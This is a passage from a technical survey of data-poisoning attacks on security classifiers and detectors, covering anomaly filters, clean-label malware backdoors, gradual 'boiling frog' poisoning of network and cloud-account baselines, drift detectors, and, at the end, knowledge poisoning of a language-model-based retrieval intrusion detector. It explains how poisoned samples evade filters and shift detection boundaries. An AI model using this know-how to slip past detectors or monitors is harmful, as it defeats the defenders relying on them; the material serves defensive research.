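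Lan and colleagues did test a related method, a filter that removes a training sample if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. The 100 copies of TikTok were one another's nearest neighbours and all had the same wrong label, so the filter tended to keep them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs against every model. The filter also removed useful data. With no attack, it cut the share of malware that the MalScan detector caught from 66.8% to 18.5% or less at the stricter false-positive rate. Grouping the copies before comparing labels might stop the filter from keeping them, since their shared label would then count only once.

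Delayed rescanning means waiting weeks or months, then scanning the file again with updated engines before using its label. This should help most against hidden malware, because vendors may have added new signatures in the meantime. It is less promising against defamation. In the Android attack, the harmless app contained a known malicious file, so an engine could keep flagging it indefinitely. Waiting also means that the model learns about new malware later. Yang and colleagues list rescanning among the practices that future experiments should cover, so its effect on this attack is unknown.

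For files whose engines disagree or whose labels change suddenly, the researchers recommend further checks, such as running the file in a sandbox or having an analyst look at it. A sandbox might expose defamation, since the altered program should still behave harmlessly. For hidden malware the result could be misleading, because the researchers did not require their poisoned files to run. An altered file that crashes immediately would look harmless, which would appear to confirm the false label.

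The vendor can also test the finished model. Bursztein recommends a fixed set of known attacks and legitimate content that every new classifier must get right before release. A set that included avp.exe would expose an attack on that program even if the overall F1 stayed the same. It could not protect a program that nobody thought to include, and the rare software that makes up most of the telemetry is the least likely to be included.

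## What anomaly filtering can and cannot remove

Anomaly filtering, also called data sanitization, needs only the sample itself, while most label checks depend on knowing where the sample came from. Before training, the defender scores every sample by how unusual it looks and deletes those with the highest scores.

The argument for doing this has four premises:

- Poisoned samples must differ from clean ones, because samples that looked just like the rest of their class would leave the model unchanged.
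- The difference is visible in the features that the filter measures.
- The defender's picture of normal data is sound.
- Deleting unusual samples costs little.

All four hold in some cases, so filtering stops some attacks. But an attacker who expects a filter can often make one of the first three fail, and the fourth is doubtful for security data even when nobody is attacking.

### Five ways to score a sample

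*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests five filters that cover most of the common approaches. In the table, *x* is a sample's features, *c* is the average of all samples with the same label, and *c′* is the average of the other class.

| Filter | Score | Samples with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | The length of *x* − *c* | Those far from their class average in any direction |
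| Slab | The size of (*c* − *c′*)·(*x* − *c*), ignoring its sign | Those far from their class average along the line that joins the two averages |
| Training loss | The loss on *x* of a model trained on the unfiltered data | Those whose label contradicts the model |
| Singular-value decomposition | The length of what remains of *x* after removing the main directions of variation in the data | Those that don't follow the main patterns |
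| Nearest neighbours | The distance from *x* to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Those with little else around them |

The distance and slab filters can rank the same samples differently. Suppose harmless programs import an average of 2 network functions and malicious ones 10, while both average 40 text strings. A harmless program with 400 strings and 2 network functions is 360 from its class centre, but its slab score is 0 because the two classes have the same average number of strings. A harmless program with 40 strings and 12 network functions is only 10 from the centre, but its slab score is 80. The distance filter would delete the first program before the second, and the slab filter would do the reverse.

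### 124 emails that passed every filter

Koh and colleagues tested the filters on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, using the counts of 5,116 words as features. A linear classifier trained on the clean emails misclassified about 3% of test emails. The researchers then added 3% of poisoned samples, or about 124 emails. Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class, which was more samples in total than the researchers had added. Even with the most effective filter, the error rose to about 24%. On a larger set of film reviews, it rose from 12% to 29%.

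One of the two ideas combined in the attacks was to group the poisoned samples, which defeats filters that judge a sample by comparing it with a few nearby samples. A lone sample 50 units from everything else has a nearest-neighbour score of about 50. If six samples lie at almost the same point, each has five close neighbours and a score near zero, however far the group is from the other data. Grouping also helps against two of the other filters. Fitting a whole group reduces the total training loss more than fitting one isolated sample, so the group's loss tends to be low. A group can also shift the data's main directions of variation towards itself.

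Koh and colleagues proved that grouping samples doesn't weaken the attack on two common kinds of linear classifier, under a condition that the filters roughly satisfy, even though the attacker gives up the freedom to spread samples out. Any model the attacker can produce with many different samples, they can also produce with copies of just two, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can make the copies distinct with small random changes.

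The researchers' other idea was to search for the most damaging poisoned samples among those that the filter would accept. They used this against filters that measure a sample's distance from its class average. Grouping the poisoned samples doesn't fool such a filter, because the average hardly moves when an attacker adds 3% of samples.

Such samples can do a lot of damage because distance from the centre becomes less useful for identifying poisoned samples as the number of features grows. With 5,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean sample lies about √5,000, or 71, from the centre, although none of its values need be unusual. Clean samples deviate in different directions, so their deviations largely cancel out in the average. An attacker could make every poisoned sample one standard deviation off in every feature, with the same features high and the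 same features low each time. Each poisoned sample would also lie 71 from the centre and have only ordinary values, but the deviations would no longer cancel out. Adding 3 such samples for every 100 clean ones would shift the average by 71 × 3/103, or about 2.1 standard deviations, in the direction of the shared pattern. With a single feature, a filter that deletes the most distant 5% of samples would limit the shift to about 0.06 standard deviations.

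This is only an illustration, because word counts are neither independent nor evenly spread. But Koh and colleagues note that the error of many traditional robust estimators also grows with the square root of the number of features. The Microsoft models described earlier had between 10,000 and 16 million features.

### How much the attacker had to know

The simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could choose the poisoned samples' features and labels. All the models were linear, and the defender applied one filter at a time. Combining filters might have helped, although two of the three attacks were designed to pass the distance, slab and loss filters together. A person reading the poisoned emails might have noticed something wrong, since word counts need not correspond to a grammatical sentence.

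The attacker's imperfect knowledge of the training method mattered mainly for the loss filter. When the defender trained with a different loss function, or made only a single pass over the data, that filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not. A vendor that keeps its training method secret may therefore get more protection from a loss filter than these experiments suggest.

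Two simpler image sets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, were harder to attack than the emails and reviews. Earlier work had proved that the distance and slab filters were enough to protect these image sets. Koh and colleagues suspected that the emails and reviews were more vulnerable because they had more features and their classes were harder to separate. Security data probably resembles the emails more than the digits.

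With the distance filter in place, the error generally rose as the defender strengthened regularisation (the penalty on large weights), because the model became less able to fit the poisoned and clean samples at the same time. In the earlier example, the penalty protected the model because the poison needed a large weight on a feature that only poisoned samples have. Here, the poison changed the weights that the clean samples relied on.

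The loss function probably explains why so few samples caused so many errors. Ordinary training minimises a loss that has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted samples can affect the model more than many well-fitted ones. Koh and colleagues point out that if a defender could directly choose the model with the fewest errors, an attacker who controlled a share *ε* of the data could add at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*) to the error on the training set. When *ε* is 3%, that is about 3 percentage points, compared with the 21 points measured on the test emails.

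Filtering did stop attackers who had not planned for it. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. Even after they improved the strongest earlier attack, it raised the email error to only 10% against the loss filter. Similarly, in the intrusion-detection experiment described earlier, a density filter removed most of the harm from an attack not designed to evade it.

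### Samples that are only unusual together

A group of poisoned samples must differ from clean data in some way, or it would just be more clean data. But the individual samples need not stand out. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues showed this with photographs in *Witches' Brew* (2020). They chose a test image for a neural network to misclassify, then slightly altered correctly labelled training images. They chose the alterations so that the small pushes these images gave the network during training added up to roughly the push it would have received from the test image with a wrong label.

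One test of an outlier filter used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 2,000 of the 50,000 images had been altered. All the altered images belonged to one class of 5,000, so deleting images from that class at random would remove two altered ones for every three clean ones.

| Share of the class deleted | Altered images removed by the filter | Altered images removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 |
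| 20% | 467 | 400 |

More than 1,500 altered images remained in the training set after the stricter filtering. In the network's internal features, they were about as far from the class centre as clean images were.

Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single sample has much effect on the model. This method doesn't require identifying the poisoned samples. But lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points, which is far too large a loss for a security product.

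Pixels are easier to adjust than the contents of a program, so the result may not carry over fully to malware. An attacker who can change only a few features of a working file has fewer ways to split a change into many small ones.

### Filters against malware backdoors

The researchers who planted clean-label backdoors in the EMBER set of Windows programs also tested three filters. The trigger was in 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training set, and used only the 17 features the researchers could change in real files. They assumed the defender expected attackers to choose influential features, so the filters examined only the 32 most important of the 2,351 features.

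Spectral signatures, a relative of the singular-value filter, scores samples by how far they lie along the main direction of variation. The researchers used it to delete the highest-scoring 15% of harmless samples. A clustering filter grouped samples by density and deleted some from each cluster, depending on how tight the cluster was. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. It counts the splits needed to separate each sample from the others, and unusual samples need fewer.

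The table gives the attack success rates against boosted trees, for the same three kinds of trigger as before.

| Values in the trigger | No filter | Clustering | Spectral signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 41% | 26% | 29% | 1% |
| Common values with little effect | 44% | 29% | 33% | 1% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 17% | 16% | 21% | 16% |

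The isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the first two cases. It also removed between about 5,000 and 11,500 clean ones, depending on whether the published counts of deleted harmless files include the poison. That is a very good result for a filter trained without labelled examples of poison.

The result is also surprising, because 6,000 files with the same trigger form the kind of group that evades a nearest-neighbour filter. A likely reason is that each tree in an isolation forest is usually built from a small random sample of the data, often 256 files. About five of those would carry the trigger, too few to form a dense cluster.

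The filter's success depended on using the right features. When the same filter used all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files, and none of the poisoned Android apps. A trigger made of a few values is hard to detect among thousands of other features that vary for ordinary reasons.

Even with the right features, the isolation forest found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger's values normally occurred together in harmless software. That trigger was also much less effective even without filtering, so evading the filter meant a weaker attack. Whether attackers would accept that depends on how many poisoned files they can supply.

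### Six defences against manipulated labels

Yang and colleagues' attack on antivirus labels avoids unusual features, because its poisoned files are nearly the same as ordinary ones and only their labels are wrong. The researchers tested six defences against it. Five were filters that deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class: spectral signatures, a combination of the distance and slab filters, a filter based on training loss, and Beatrix and SCAn, which both look for statistical traces that backdoors leave in a class. The sixth was partition voting.

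The attacker added 100 poisoned files for each of 60 targets, and the labels came from 13 antivirus engines. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92.08% of the time, averaged over eight detectors. With a defence, the reported averages ranged from 82.14% for the loss filter to 86.67% for spectral signatures. Averaging the published per-detector results gives slightly different figures, between 82.92% and 87.08%, but both sets of averages are above 80%.

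Some defences did better on particular detectors. The loss filter lowered the attack's success rate against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%, and SCAn lowered it from 90% to 67% against a detector that represents programs as graphs. In other cases, the attack succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Its success rate against MalConv2, which reads raw bytes, rose from 87% without a defence to 95% with partition voting. Part of that increase may be random variation between training runs.

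These success rates don't reliably show how many poisoned files the filters removed. With no defense, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time when it used 50 poisoned files per target instead of 100, so a filter could have removed half of them and produced much the same result. If an attacker adds far more poisoned files than the attack needs, removing most of them isn't enough to stop it.

The test of partition voting was also weak because it used only five models. Even a unanimous vote among five is guaranteed to withstand only two inserted samples, and the attack used 100 for each target. A vote among hundreds of models would give a stronger guarantee but reduce accuracy, as discussed earlier.

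### Where the idea of normal comes from

All five filters tested by Koh and colleagues calculate what is normal from training data that includes the poison. This matters more for some filters than for others. An attacker who controls 3% of the data can barely move a class average but can easily supply the five neighbours that make a poisoned sample look normal.

A defender with a set of verified samples could measure each unverified sample's distance to those alone, so that poisoned samples could not make one another look normal. But a small verified set may not cover all legitimate software, so the filter may delete clean samples unlike any in the set. A set large enough to avoid this problem might also be large enough to train the model, making the unverified data unnecessary. Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without hurting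 performance.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz et al., 2024) measured how much verified data one existing defence, Selective Amnesia, needs. Instead of filtering the training data, Selective Amnesia trains a neural network on wrong labels to make it forget what it has learned, then restores its performance with clean data. On a backdoored botnet detector, clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not prevent the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not eliminate the backdoor. For a training set of a million samples, experts would have to verify 50,000 samples to reach 5%.

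### Building up from the largest cluster

Severi and colleagues then designed a defence that needs no verified data. It relies on two assumptions about clean-label backdoors: all the poisoned samples carry the label "harmless", and there are relatively few of them. It works in five steps:

1. Use a decision tree to rank the features and keep only the most important ones. The researchers kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows files.
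2. Group the samples labelled harmless into clusters by density, using only those features.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the samples labelled malicious.
4. Calculate the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat.
5. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in the training data, then discard the rest.

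Samples that share a trigger have similar values in the important features, so the method tends to group them into the same few clusters. A model that has never trained on those clusters usually has a high loss on them because their features don't match their label, so they stay near the end of the queue.

The researchers tested the defence on two of the backdoor attacks described earlier, one on botnet traffic and one on Windows files. The detectors in the table were boosted trees.

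| Data | Poison share | Success without defence | Success after discarding clusters | F1 after discarding clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0.859 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 0.948 |
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 0.954 |
| Botnet traffic | 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 0.965 |
| Windows files | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 0.982 |
| Windows files | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 0.982 |
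| Windows files | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 0.982 |
| Windows files | 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 0.982 |

A variant of the method looks for clusters on which the loss changes unusually sharply after the model trains on them. It also worked against the trigger made of values that occur together in harmless files, which had defeated the isolation forest. It cut that attack's success rate from 49.0% to 1.5% at a poison share of 4%, and from 9.1% to 1.8% at a share of 1%.

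These results are much better than those of the earlier filters, but the defence discards useful data along with the poison, which probably explains the F1 of 0.859 in the first row. The researchers tried to keep more information by altering suspicious samples instead of discarding them, replacing the values of important features with values taken at random from samples the method considered clean. On botnet traffic, this raised the lowest F1 to 0.906 and kept the attack success rate at 11% or less. On Windows files, it lowered the false-positive rate by about 0.4 percentage points compared with discarding, which would mean about 4,000 fewer false alarms per million harmless files. But it gave poor protection there. With a poison share of 2%, attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time, more often than with no defence.

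The evidence on Windows files is also more limited than it may appear from the table. To save time, the researchers used a tenth of EMBER's labelled files, and they ran each experiment only twice.

The defence also assumes that every sample labelled malicious is clean. That is reasonable for these backdoors, but the defence would not work against an attacker who gets copies of a legitimate program labelled as malware. Severi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt by mixing important and unimportant features in the trigger. The poisoned samples would then be less likely to cluster together, although the attack would probably also succeed less often.

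### Nearly everything a filter deletes is clean

Poisoned samples are so scarce that even an excellent filter deletes mostly clean data. Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 samples contains 600 poisoned ones (0.06%), and a filter deletes the most unusual 5%. If the 50,000 deleted samples include all 600 poisoned ones, the other 49,400 are clean, and the filter's precision is 1.2%.

That is the best case. Deleting 50,000 samples at random would remove about 30 of the 600. A filter that beat chance by a factor of only 1.17, as the stricter setting in the photograph experiment did, would remove about 35 and leave 565.

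Deleting fewer samples raises the possible precision but requires a much more accurate filter. If the filter catches all 600 poisoned samples, it can delete only 600 of the 999,400 clean ones for half of the deleted samples to be poisoned, a false-positive rate of 0.06%. Legitimate software is so varied that far more than 0.06% of it is likely to look odd.

The defender could have people check the suspicious samples instead of deleting them automatically. At five minutes each, 50,000 samples would take one analyst about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A vendor that retrains its models every day could not do this for each new version. It could check a few hundred of the highest-scoring samples, but poison designed to pass the filter would not be among them.

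### The cost to rare software and new malware

Low precision matters more because the clean samples a filter deletes are the ones with the fewest substitutes. Deleting a random 5% would matter less, since a model trained on 950,000 samples is usually about as good as one trained on a million. Severi and colleagues warn that discarding clusters may hurt a model most on uncommon test samples.

To estimate how large that harm could be, suppose that 5% of all files belong to 50,000 small groups, each of which makes up one millionth of all files. The groups might be in-house tools or obscure device drivers. A training set of a million files would contain one file from each group on average. By chance, about 37% of the groups would have no files in the set, 37% would have exactly one, and the rest would have two or more.

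The groups with exactly one training sample will account for about 1.8% of future files. If the model classifies a group correctly when it has trained on a sample from that group, and is right half the time otherwise, deleting those single samples raises its overall error by about 0.9 percentage points. That would be a serious increase, since vendors often aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because many rare programs resemble common ones and the model can recognise them without a sample of their own.

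The example also shows why this problem is hard to avoid. A model can benefit from a single correct sample only if one sample is enough to determine how it treats a small group, and the same sensitivity lets a single wrong sample do harm. A defender who removes all isolated samples avoids that harm but also loses the benefit of the correct ones.

Anomaly filters have the same difficulty with new malware. The first samples of a new family may look like nothing else in the malicious class, so a distance filter gives them high scores. If they resemble harmless software instead, a loss filter gives them high scores. Suppose the malicious class has 500,000 samples, including 200 that a vendor has just collected from a new family. A filter that deletes 5% of the class removes 25,000 samples, which could include all 200. If it does, the detector learns nothing about the family until there are enough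 samples for it to look normal.

The vendor might not notice. If 200 malicious samples in 500,000 belong to the new family, missing all of them lowers recall by 0.04 percentage points. If the vendor applies the same filter to its test data, the filter removes those files from the test too, and measured performance may even improve.

Filtering can also reduce the number of poisoned samples a later attack needs. In the simple decision tree described earlier, an attacker needs 21 poisoned samples to outvote 20 clean ones in a leaf. If a filter has already deleted 15 of the clean samples as unusual, 6 poisoned ones are enough, provided they pass the filter. Koh and colleagues mention that an attacker might place samples to make the defender throw out especially useful clean data. They did not include this in their attacks, so their results may understate what such an attacker could do.

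Giving unusual samples less weight, instead of deleting them, lets the model still learn something from them, but it doesn't remove the problem. If each of the 20 clean samples in the leaf counts for a tenth of a normal sample, together they count for two, and an attacker can outvote them with three samples that look ordinary enough to keep full weight.

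## Slow poisoning of detectors that keep learning

A filter compares each new sample with the data a detector already has. If the detector trains on the samples the filter accepts, an attacker can gradually change what counts as normal, using steps that are each too small for the filter to reject.

Detectors have to keep learning because normal activity changes. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a newly installed network application. Its traffic may be unlike anything in the training set, so an intrusion detector may flag it until engineers retrain the model on recent data. Engineers often train the next version on samples the current one accepted as normal, so each accepted sample can shift what the detector accepts next.

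### Moving the boundary one sample at a time

A simple detector of this kind stores *n* normal samples, computes their mean, and accepts anything within a radius *r* of it. To make it accept a sample a distance *D* outside this boundary, an attacker has to move the mean by *D* towards that sample. The attacker does best by sending points that the detector only just accepts, each a distance *r* from the current mean in the direction of the target.

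With a fixed memory, each new point replaces an average old one and moves the mean by *r*/*n*. Moving the mean by *D* therefore takes *nD*/*r* points.

If the detector keeps its whole history, the mean gets harder to move as data accumulate. The *i*-th added point moves it by only *r*/(*n* + *i*), and the total shift after *i* points is about *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*). Moving the mean by *D* therefore takes about *n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1) points. The table shows both results for *n* = 1,000.

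| Distance to move, in radii | Points needed, fixed memory | Points needed, full history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 221 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, reached the same two formulas and credit the exponential result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. They object that a detector with unlimited memory adapts poorly when legitimate behaviour changes. The accumulated old data slow its response to legitimate changes just as they slow an attacker's progress. A long memory also gives little protection when the target is close to the boundary, as the first row of the table shows.

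With a fixed memory, the result depends on which old sample the detector drops. Dropping one at random gives the same *nD*/*r* on average. Kloft and Laskov expected that dropping the new point's nearest neighbour might work better, because it preserves the variety of the stored data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced at a steady rate, and with 100 features it was almost as fast as before. They did not analyse the common rule of dropping the oldest sample. This rule helps the attacker because the dropped samples lie behind the moving mean. Under the same assumptions, the attacker then needs about 1,160 points to move the mean by two radii, instead of 2,000.

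### When honest traffic pulls back

These counts assume that the attacker supplies every new sample. If the attacker supplies only a share *ν* and the rest is honest, the honest samples keep pulling the mean back towards its original position. Once the mean has moved a distance *d*, an average new sample moves it forward by *νr*/*n* and back by (1 − *ν*)*d*/*n*. The two cancel when

*d* = *rν* / (1 − *ν*)

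On average, the attacker cannot get past this distance, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 radii if the attacker controls 5% of the data, and one radius if the attacker controls half. Moving the mean by two radii takes more than two thirds of the data.

Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. They set the radius so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal requests. The attacks were very close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of the attack that needed the most, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

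If the attacker sends 16% of the requests, the formula predicts success after about 3.3 times as many requests as the detector stores. For a detector that stores 1,000, that is about 3,300 requests, including about 530 from the attacker. The attack is much harder on a busy server. Sending 5% of the traffic takes 50,000 requests a day on a site that gets a million, but may take only a few dozen on a little-used internal service.

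The limit assumes that the detector accepts all honest traffic, even after the mean has moved. In practice, the detector may start to reject some honest traffic, and the rejected samples no longer pull the mean back. But each rejection is also a false alarm that the defender can monitor. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), a longer paper, also analyses attacks under a bounded false-positive rate and concludes that external constraints, properly used, can put a strict upper limit on what the attacker gains.

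### A backbone detector that retrained every week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined gradual poisoning of a detector that monitors a whole network for floods of traffic from one node to another, as in a denial-of-service attack. The study used traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes.

The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats the top four directions as normal and raises an alert if too much of a new measurement lies outside them. An attacker can therefore make a direction look normal by adding variation along it.

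Suppose a flood has size 30 and the detector allows a remainder of up to 10. If the flood is at right angles to the normal directions, the remainder is the full 30 and the detector raises an alert. If poisoning tilts the normal directions to within 19 degrees of the flood, the remainder is 30 × sin 19°, or about 9.8, and the flood goes undetected.

The attacker in the study could add useless traffic, known as chaff, along the route of the planned flood, but could not remove or delay other people's traffic. One strategy added chaff at random. Another added more when traffic was already heavy, which increases the variation more efficiently. To find the worst case, the researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, though they considered this unrealistic.

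The same team had published some of the results a year earlier in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). The unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. One week of chaff that added 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Using more than four principal components did not help.

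In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker added more chaff each week. The detector retrained weekly on only the traffic it hadn't flagged, so it served as its own anomaly filter. A small increase in chaff was less likely to be flagged, and the next model then treated it as normal traffic. When the chaff grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

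In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Blaine Nelson (2010) increased the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

### A robust replacement

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a replacement detector, also called Antidote, that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. This measure is the median of the values' distances from their own median, so a few bursts of chaff hardly affect it. The new detector also sets its alert threshold by assuming that the remainders follow a Laplace distribution. The original threshold assumed a Gaussian distribution, which has shorter tails and allowed for fewer large values than the remainders included.

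Rubinstein and colleagues reported that Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector without an attack and much better during one. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed close to random guessing. Nelson found that 10% chaff badly degraded the original detector but affected Antidote only slightly. However, protection varied across the network. Two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were especially exposed under the original method, and a flow at the Washington node remained moderately exposed under both.

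The chaff strategies were designed to increase variance, which the new detector does not measure, so the results are less informative about an attacker who adapts to that detector. The median absolute deviation also depends on most of the measurements being clean, so an attacker who added chaff during more than half of each week's intervals should be able to shift it.

### Why drift and poisoning look alike

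A backup job that grows by 5% a week can leave much the same traffic record as a Boiling Frog attack. Both gradually produce samples unlike the original training data. A detector that adapts to the backup job will also adapt to the attack unless it has other evidence, such as which machine sent the traffic and why.

Engineers use drift detectors to decide when to retrain a model. Some monitor the model's error rate. Yudin and colleagues point out that this can miss clean-label poisoning, because the model may classify the poisoned samples correctly. Others measure how far recent data have moved from the original data. They need many samples, so a few poisoned ones can go unnoticed among many harmless new ones. If the harmless samples then trigger retraining, the poisoned ones enter the training set with them.

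Yudin and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding noise. They assumed the worst case, in which the model already contains a backdoor. Their method makes many noisy copies of a sample at each of several noise levels, and averages the model's malware score over the copies. It then calculates how much the average has changed:

change = 100 × |average score with noise − score without noise| / |score without noise|

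If a malicious sample passes only because of a trigger, enough noise should break the trigger and change the score sharply. The researchers expected a smaller change for samples that had merely drifted, and the smallest for samples like those in the training data. They tested the method on a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector, using the clean-label backdoors that Severi, Meyer and colleagues had developed. They describe the results as preliminary but report a strong signal. They found that methods built to detect only drift or only poisoning did not reliably detect the other.

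The test is probably better at catching someone who uses a backdoor than someone who plants one. A harmless file with the trigger stays harmless when noise breaks the trigger, so its score may hardly change. The formula is also unstable for samples whose original score is near zero, because dividing by a tiny number makes even a small change look large.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

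A vendor can use a drift detector to choose which new files its analysts examine. An attacker's malware then has to get the classifier to label it harmless and also keep the drift detector from ranking it among the most unusual files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) reports how attacks fare against both at once.

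The researchers used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. Analysts could inspect the 500 most drifted files from one month, about 8% of the new Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data, put a trigger into harmless files, and later added it to malware. The researchers repeated each attack 30 times and counted it as a success only when the malware passed both checks.

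CADE and Transcendent, the two drift detectors tested, measure unusualness differently. CADE uses an autoencoder, which compresses each file into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the file from them. CADE then measures how far the compressed file is from the centre of each class, and counts it as drifted if it is far from every centre. Transcendent, in the version tested, uses the same compressed numbers but measures the distance to a boundary between the classes. It uses that distance to calculate what share of a class's training samples fit the class no better than the new file does.

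CADE can therefore flag a file far out on the harmless side that Transcendent accepts. Evasion tests, in which the attacker altered malware without poisoning the model, showed this difference. Very large alterations made the attack less successful against the combination with CADE, because they left the files far from the centre of the harmless class. Against Transcendent, attacks with large alterations could succeed more often if the attacker designed them to fool a classifier rather than to move the files towards that centre.

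Adding more poisoned files could also make the attack less successful overall, particularly with CADE and the Android apps. According to the researchers, the autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them. So many different files can't all fit near the centre of the harmless class, so training pushes them outwards. Malware with the trigger then ends up in the same outlying region, and the drift detector sends it to the analysts.

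This protection is a side effect of how an autoencoder works, and an attacker could respond by using fewer poisoned files. The experiments covered only one round of retraining, so they don't show what would happen if the attacker added a few files every month.

### When analysts examine the most unusual samples

Sending unusual samples to analysts solves one problem with anomaly filtering, because the vendor can keep rare legitimate programs instead of deleting them. Analysts can also recognise new malware that the classifier missed, and blocking it protects customers immediately.

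But it also gives attackers a way into the training set. In the Toronto study, the new files that had drifted most went into the training data for the next model, so an attacker could insert a trigger just by making a harmless file look unusual. The researchers assumed that analysts labelled every file correctly, which does not stop a clean-label backdoor, but had too many files to notice subtle changes.

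Selecting the most drifted files can also greatly increase the attacker's share of the data. About 6,200 Windows files arrived in the month the researchers used. If 100 of them were poisoned and all 100 ranked among the 500 most drifted, the attacker would have supplied 1.6% of the month's files but 20% of those that analysts examined and passed on for training. All 500 files would make up only about 1.4% of the new training set, but backdoors in earlier experiments worked with a smaller share.

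An attacker could also use up the analysts' time by submitting five hundred strange but harmless files. If each ranked above the real new malware, they would fill the analysts' list. The study did not test this attack or compare analyst selection with a random choice of files, so it doesn't show whether selection does more good than harm. Including some randomly chosen files in the list would at least prevent an attacker from filling it completely.

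### Learned baselines for cloud accounts

Cloud services keep audit logs, which record the calls each account makes, such as calls to read a stored file, start a server or create a user. A detector can use these logs to learn a baseline of which calls each account makes, how often, and from where. It raises an alert when an account departs from its baseline.

The formula for limited control shows why an individual baseline is vulnerable, since *ν* is the attacker's share of the data behind that baseline, not of the whole log. Someone who has taken over one account out of 10,000 may produce a tiny fraction of the company's log entries but 80% of the entries for that account. At *ν* = 0.8, the attacker can move the mean by up to four radii. If the account was idle before, there is little legitimate data to pull the baseline back. Comparing the account with similar ones reduces the attacker's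 share, but the detector then has to allow for all the legitimate differences between them.

A baseline can also move faster than the earlier formulas suggest if its tolerance grows with its average. Suppose an account reads 100 files a day, and the detector raises an alert when a day's total exceeds twice the average. The detector updates the average daily, giving the new day's total a weight of one thirtieth. An attacker who keeps the total at exactly twice the average makes the average grow by 3.3% a day. After 50 days the average is above 500, so reading 1,000 files a day raises no alert.

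Comparing the current average with one from two months earlier would reveal the fivefold rise, but a legitimate project to move data could produce the same rise. A fixed limit on sensitive actions would not move, but someone has to set and update it by hand.

These are calculations, not measurements. Kloft and Laskov used network traffic in their experiments, as did Rubinstein and colleagues, and the Toronto researchers used program files. None of them used cloud audit logs, where accounts vary greatly in how much and how regularly they are active. It remains uncertain how quickly an attacker could move a real cloud baseline and how many alerts the attempt would cause.

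Slow poisoning also differs from evasion, which leaves the detector's baseline unchanged. For example, an attacker with a stolen password may escape detection by making only the calls that the account often makes. After the attacker leaves, the detector works as well as before, whereas a poisoned baseline stays too permissive until new data correct it.

### Detectors that look up stored examples

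Some newer detectors learn without retraining. They store labelled examples, find the ones most similar to a new event, and give them to a language model, which decides whether the event is an attack. Anyone who can add examples to the store can immediately influence the model's decisions. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector on network flows, with 2,000 stored examples and five retrieved for each decision.

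The simulated attacker added descriptions of real attacks labelled as harmless. The researchers' defence compares each stored example with the average example of every class. If the closest average belongs to a class other than the example's label, the defence moves the example down the ranking instead of deleting it. The table gives the F1 score averaged over ten classes of traffic.

| Poisoned examples, relative to the store | F1 without defence | F1 with defence |
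|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
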